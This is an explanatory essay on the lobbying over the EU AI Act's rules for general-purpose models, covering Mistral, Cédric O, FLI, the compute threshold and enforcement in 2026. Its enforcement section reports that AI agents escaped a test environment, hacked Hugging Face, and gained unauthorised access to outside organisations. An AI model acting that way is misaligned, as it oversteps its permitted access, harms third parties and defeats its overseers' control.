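O was a digital adviser to Macron and the prime minister from 2017, then the minister responsible for digital affairs from 2019 until May 2022. Eleven months later he co-founded Mistral. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) lists him among the company's original advisers and major shareholders.

On 26 November 2023 O and Tegmark argued about this on X. Tegmark wrote that "former officeholders should not engage in political activities related to their former portfolio", as Meyer reported the next day. According to Mowshowitz's *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik* (2023), a weekly review of AI news, Tegmark also called O's conduct hypocritical, said it looked like corruption, and dismissed his arguments as nonsense. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also argued against Tegmark. Mowshowitz thought O and LeCun were, if anything, harsher to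 Tegmark than he was to them.

The charge of hypocrisy rests mainly on a remark O made at a technology conference in New York in 2022, while he was still a minister. "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," he said, and he was willing to accept that this would mean different rules in Europe and the United States. By June 2023 he was helping to organise the letter from 150 companies against the Parliament's text. According to VentureBeat, he said in October that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form.

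These statements are compatible if O wanted strict rules for uses and none for models. He defended himself in roughly this way at the same parliamentary inquiry, the day after Mensch appeared. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O said under oath that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send the committee quotations to prove it. He regretted the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk uses, although his new company, which makes educational AI for children, would have to follow them. He would also have accepted very strong obligations for companies with enough users to dominate a market, but he saw no sense in regulating a model because of the computing power used to train it.

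O's account of the dates is less convincing. Cyrielle Chatelain, the committee's rapporteur, suggested that his view had changed between his time in government and his work for Mistral. He replied that the provisions he objected to had appeared only in September 2023. But the Parliament had adopted Article 28b in June, and his own letter had attacked it that month. France's draft rules for general-purpose AI had come out in May 2022, the month he left office.

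It is also unclear whether O was allowed to do this work. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. It adds that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. That figure may be the shares' value on paper, since Mistral was not listed on a stock exchange.

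If Corporate Europe Observatory describes the restrictions correctly, it is hard to see how O could have owned those shares. He held them through his consulting company, Nopeunteo, but the group does not say whether this mattered to the authority. In 2026, the committee did not ask him about the restrictions.

Evidence that O broke the ban on lobbying is thinner. Social Europe says that he played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose rules for foundation models, which is the kind of work the ban was meant to prevent. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify any occasion when he lobbied a former colleague. He did, however, sit with Mensch, Meta and Google on an advisory committee on generative AI that Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had set up. A ban on lobbying former colleagues is of limited use if they ask for the advice. Tegmark's complaint that former ministers should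 not do such work at all was therefore stronger than any accusation of corruption, for which he had no proof.

### Microsoft's €15 million

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. Mistral and its supporters had argued for months that strict rules would leave Europe dependent on American technology, so the announcement was awkward for them.

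Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already in preparation during negotiations on the Act. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was talking to Microsoft while "lobbying fiercely to soften" the Act. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the transparency rules. The French government denied the suspicion. The Commission separately announced it would examine the partnership under competition law.

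The overlap gave Mistral a conflict of interest that the governments relying on its advice would have wanted to know about, but it does not show that Mistral took instructions from Microsoft. Microsoft would have benefited from Mistral's campaign even if the two companies had never spoken. The investment was about a seventh of what Mistral had raised by the summer of 2023, and Mistral had opposed rules on models for its own reasons. By October, Microsoft had also accepted rules for the most capable models, while Mensch was still attacking such rules in November.

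Mistral also had American investors before Microsoft, including Eric Schmidt. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that venture capital funds held less than 30% of the company. He said he would have been delighted to take European investors, but there were none. His account supports his complaint about European capital markets, but the American investment also makes Mistral less independent of American interests than its defenders implied in 2023.

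### FLI's money and motives

FLI also lobbied, and some of its wealthy backers had interests in AI. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn led an early funding round for the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, an early donor to FLI, founded the AI company xAI in 2023.

Article 28b could have protected companies like Anthropic from smaller competitors, but the October plan would have put the heaviest duties on those companies. Although FLI's donors had interests in the outcome, FLI was asking for rules that would have cost those companies money.

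Mowshowitz pointed out that people can present almost any AI policy as a gift to the big technology companies, because those companies are so far ahead. He still thought they would welcome an exemption for building the largest models, which they were uniquely placed to do.

Another criticism concerns FLI's warnings about catastrophe. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk had helped the large companies by giving their executives access to political leaders, letting them promise voluntary measures against distant dangers, and drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. This describes the companies better than FLI, which wanted binding rules and emphasised biased products already on sale. But FLI had done much to spread the warnings. According to The Guardian (2023), more than 30,000 people, including Musk, had signed the pause letter that Tegmark organised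 in March 2023.

O thinks the warnings had the opposite effect. He told the Assemblée nationale that the Commission "woke up" after "Elon Musk's letter" and decided it urgently had to regulate large models. He almost certainly meant Tegmark's letter. If he is right, FLI influenced the Act at least as much as Mistral did. However, the member states had agreed on rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, and the Parliament had been debating the subject since that summer, months before the letter. The letter may have made the Commission more willing to single out the most powerful models, as it first proposed doing the following autumn.

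## The December 2023 agreement and how the rules have worked since

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models for about a month. Within days of their joint paper, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiered approach in a milder form. It replaced the Parliament's term "foundation models" with *general-purpose AI models*, the final Act's term for roughly the same thing. All developers would have to document their models, much like the model cards the three governments wanted. Developers of models with "systemic" risks would have to do more, and codes of practice would settle the details.

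The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023. The negotiators agreed on the rules for models during the first night and spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition. They announced a deal late on 8 December, after 36 hours of negotiations by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

France and Germany could still have opposed the text when the member states voted on it. A few days after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating technology it no longer produced. But Germany announced at the end of January 2024 that it would support the text, which left France little chance of finding enough allies to block it. The member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February. Both governments had obtained much of what they wanted for their start-ups, and voting no would have endangered the rest of the law a few months before the European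 elections. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What model developers have to do

As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of any such model must:

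- write technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who have reserved their rights;
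- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

*Article 55* of the Act, available on FLI's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattacks.

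The ten-person firm with the recruitment tool benefits mainly from Article 53, which requires the model's developer to tell the firm what kinds of data went into the model, where they came from and how the developer selected them. If the developer does not, the firm can complain to the AI Office. But unless the model falls in the systemic tier, the Act does not oblige its developer to reduce a bias against foreign-sounding names.

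The Commission has also dealt with a worry about Article 28b. If the small firm retrains the model to write rejection letters, it becomes a model provider only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, it must document only its own changes.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in the systemic tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual estimate of training computation is:

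FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads in training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure corrects it, which gives the factor of six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes to:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

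This is just below the threshold, and 17 trillion tokens would put the model above it. The Commission's figures fit the formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count the computation used to fine-tune a model and to generate private synthetic data, including data they later discard. They can leave out testing, and their estimate can be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

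The European AI Forum had predicted in October 2023 that companies would easily get round a threshold based on computing power. The guidelines leave one obvious way to do so. A developer can train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one (a technique called distillation), and leave the computing power used to train the large model out of the smaller one's total. The Commission can still put the smaller model in the systemic tier because of its abilities or its number of users, but the Commission must then show that the model belongs there. A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is not capable enough to belong in that tier.

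The Forum also said that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The Commission can change the number, but it was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 2026. Just before the Parliament voted in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only GPT-4 exceeded that number. Google's Gemini Ultra probably did too, and developers have since released many more models that exceed it.

It is difficult to tell from public figures whether Mistral has joined them. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number goes in the formula. The model would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Mistral has not published how many it used, but it did disclose that it trained the model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate, these would pass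 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three months. The model could therefore be above or below the threshold.

### Open models and fines

The answer matters to Mistral partly because of the exemption for open-source models. Providers who release a model under a free licence, and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information, do not have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or for companies building on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or models that the provider charges people to use, although a provider can sell optional support without losing it.

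This was a clear gain for Mistral, since Article 28b had covered open models in full. The small recruitment firm loses some help if it builds on an open model, but the developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations, and the firm can download the model and test it.

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it, five times the maximum rate for larger companies. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but start-ups had more reason to worry about this clause than about the cost of documentation. The Commission can also fine providers for withholding information and order a model off the market.

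### What each side won

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for all foundation models | Codes of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding for all general-purpose models, with fines |
| Information for companies building on the model | All models | Model card | All models except exempt open-source ones |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | Left to the codes | Models with systemic risk |
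| Independent experts in testing | All models | No requirement | No explicit requirement in Article 55 |
| Training data | Check suitability and bias | Publish results of bias studies | Document the data and its origins |
| Summary of training content | Copyrighted material, for generative models | No requirement | All content, for all models |
| Energy use | Follow standards once they exist | No requirement | Document consumption |
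| Registration | All models, in an EU database | No requirement | Notify the Commission of models that meet the threshold |

The Parliament succeeded in making the law bind model developers, and it got a broader training summary than it had asked for. But it lost most of the substance of Article 28b for ordinary models. Their developers now have to describe how they built their models and respect copyright, but face few rules on how safe those models must be.

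The Spanish plan of October 2023 is a better baseline for judging what the three governments achieved, because the Parliament had given up on equal treatment by then. The plan included red-teaming reports for all models and testing by vetted outsiders for the most capable ones, but Articles 53 and 55 contain neither. The governments' resistance probably helped to remove them, though the negotiators might have traded them away anyway.

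Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for Big Tech and complained that "only a set of transparency rules remains" for most models. The complaint is broadly accurate, but "victory" is harder to defend because the Act kept a special tier for the most capable models. Google had opposed that tier, though Microsoft had accepted it.

The two European start-ups were content. Andrulis said "a lot of work" had improved the text "on the finish line". Mensch found the Act manageable but still objected to any rule that would make him disclose business secrets. FLI had wanted much more, but by 2025 its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, was defending the adopted safeguards against calls to cut them.

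### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, and a developer could reasonably be unsure what counts as adequate testing. The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to clarify such points. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Signing the code is voluntary, as it would have been with the codes of conduct in the joint paper, but the duties apply to companies either way. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce fines for those that have. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

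The day before the code of practice was published, members of the Parliament from several parties protested against late changes that removed "public transparency" and weakened provisions on assessing and reducing risk (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). The complaint resembles the one about the Act itself. The Parliament had won binding duties in 2023 but had little control over the code that specified them.

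OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused altogether, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* noted. Companies without a model in the systemic tier may also take on the safety commitments, so Mistral's signature does not establish whether it has one.

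A week before the code came out, Mensch had joined the heads of more than forty European companies in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including the rules for models. He had been milder that March, when he considered the Act premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state", and thought the fragmented European market was a bigger problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). A company can sign a code and still want more time, but Mensch had less need of a two-year pause if he could manage the rules comfortably.

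The duties for models applied from 2 August 2025 as planned, but the rules for high-risk uses were delayed. For example, some deployers must assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The original date was August 2026. For now, the EU has nearly the reverse of what the three governments wanted, which was a law on applications with voluntary codes for models.

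By the time Aleph Alpha signed the code, it had largely stopped competing to build the best models. Andrulis told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps firms and public authorities use AI, including models from other developers. Germany had resisted the rules partly to protect Aleph Alpha, but the company changed course for commercial reasons within a year of the deal, before any of the duties applied.

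### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on models until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

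By then the AI Office had two serious incidents to deal with. During the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

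Uuk reported that the Commission asked both companies in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies", according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

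Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on the two incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act's rules do not apply to models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cyberattacks related to a model among the incidents that providers must report, though the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the models involved were already on sale, the exemption would be much less of an obstacle to an investigation.

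A law that regulated only uses would have given the Commission even less basis for acting, because no customer had used the agents for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk and the developers were running the tests themselves.

In an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, The Future Society, two other non-profits and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. This reliance on self-reporting will remain a weakness whatever the lawyers decide. Critics of the joint paper raised much the same concern about model cards in 2023. The AI Office at least has the right to demand access to a model and evaluate it, which the governance body in the joint paper would not clearly have had.

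### Mistral's complaint about its rivals

The incidents led to new calls for regulation in the United States, including from AI companies. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that they were working on a body to oversee the risks of AI. Mistral responded that "some actors" were using the moment to strengthen their market position by promoting rules designed to favour them over competitors, according to an AFP story in Estado de Minas, *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores* (2026). In June, Mensch had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to stop others from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

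Mistral now also conceded that models become "powerful actors" once they have some freedom to act and access to tools, and that careless use of agents had already had serious consequences. Mensch had not conceded this in 2023, when he saw nothing in the behaviour of models that called for special rules. Mistral's remedies were suitable infrastructure, supervision and strict separation of access rights. These are mostly matters for whoever runs the model, so Mistral could still prefer rules on how models are used. In the summer's incidents, however, the companies running the agents had also developed them.

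The accusation about motives fits the European rules badly, though Mistral did not say in its statement which rules it meant. The extra duties in Article 55 fall mainly on the largest developers, and the two companies Mensch named are the ones the Commission may soon investigate. The accusation is still plausible, since an established company can afford a licence or an audit more easily than a newcomer can. Mensch would have a stronger case against an American scheme that imposed the same costs on every developer, whatever the size of its models.
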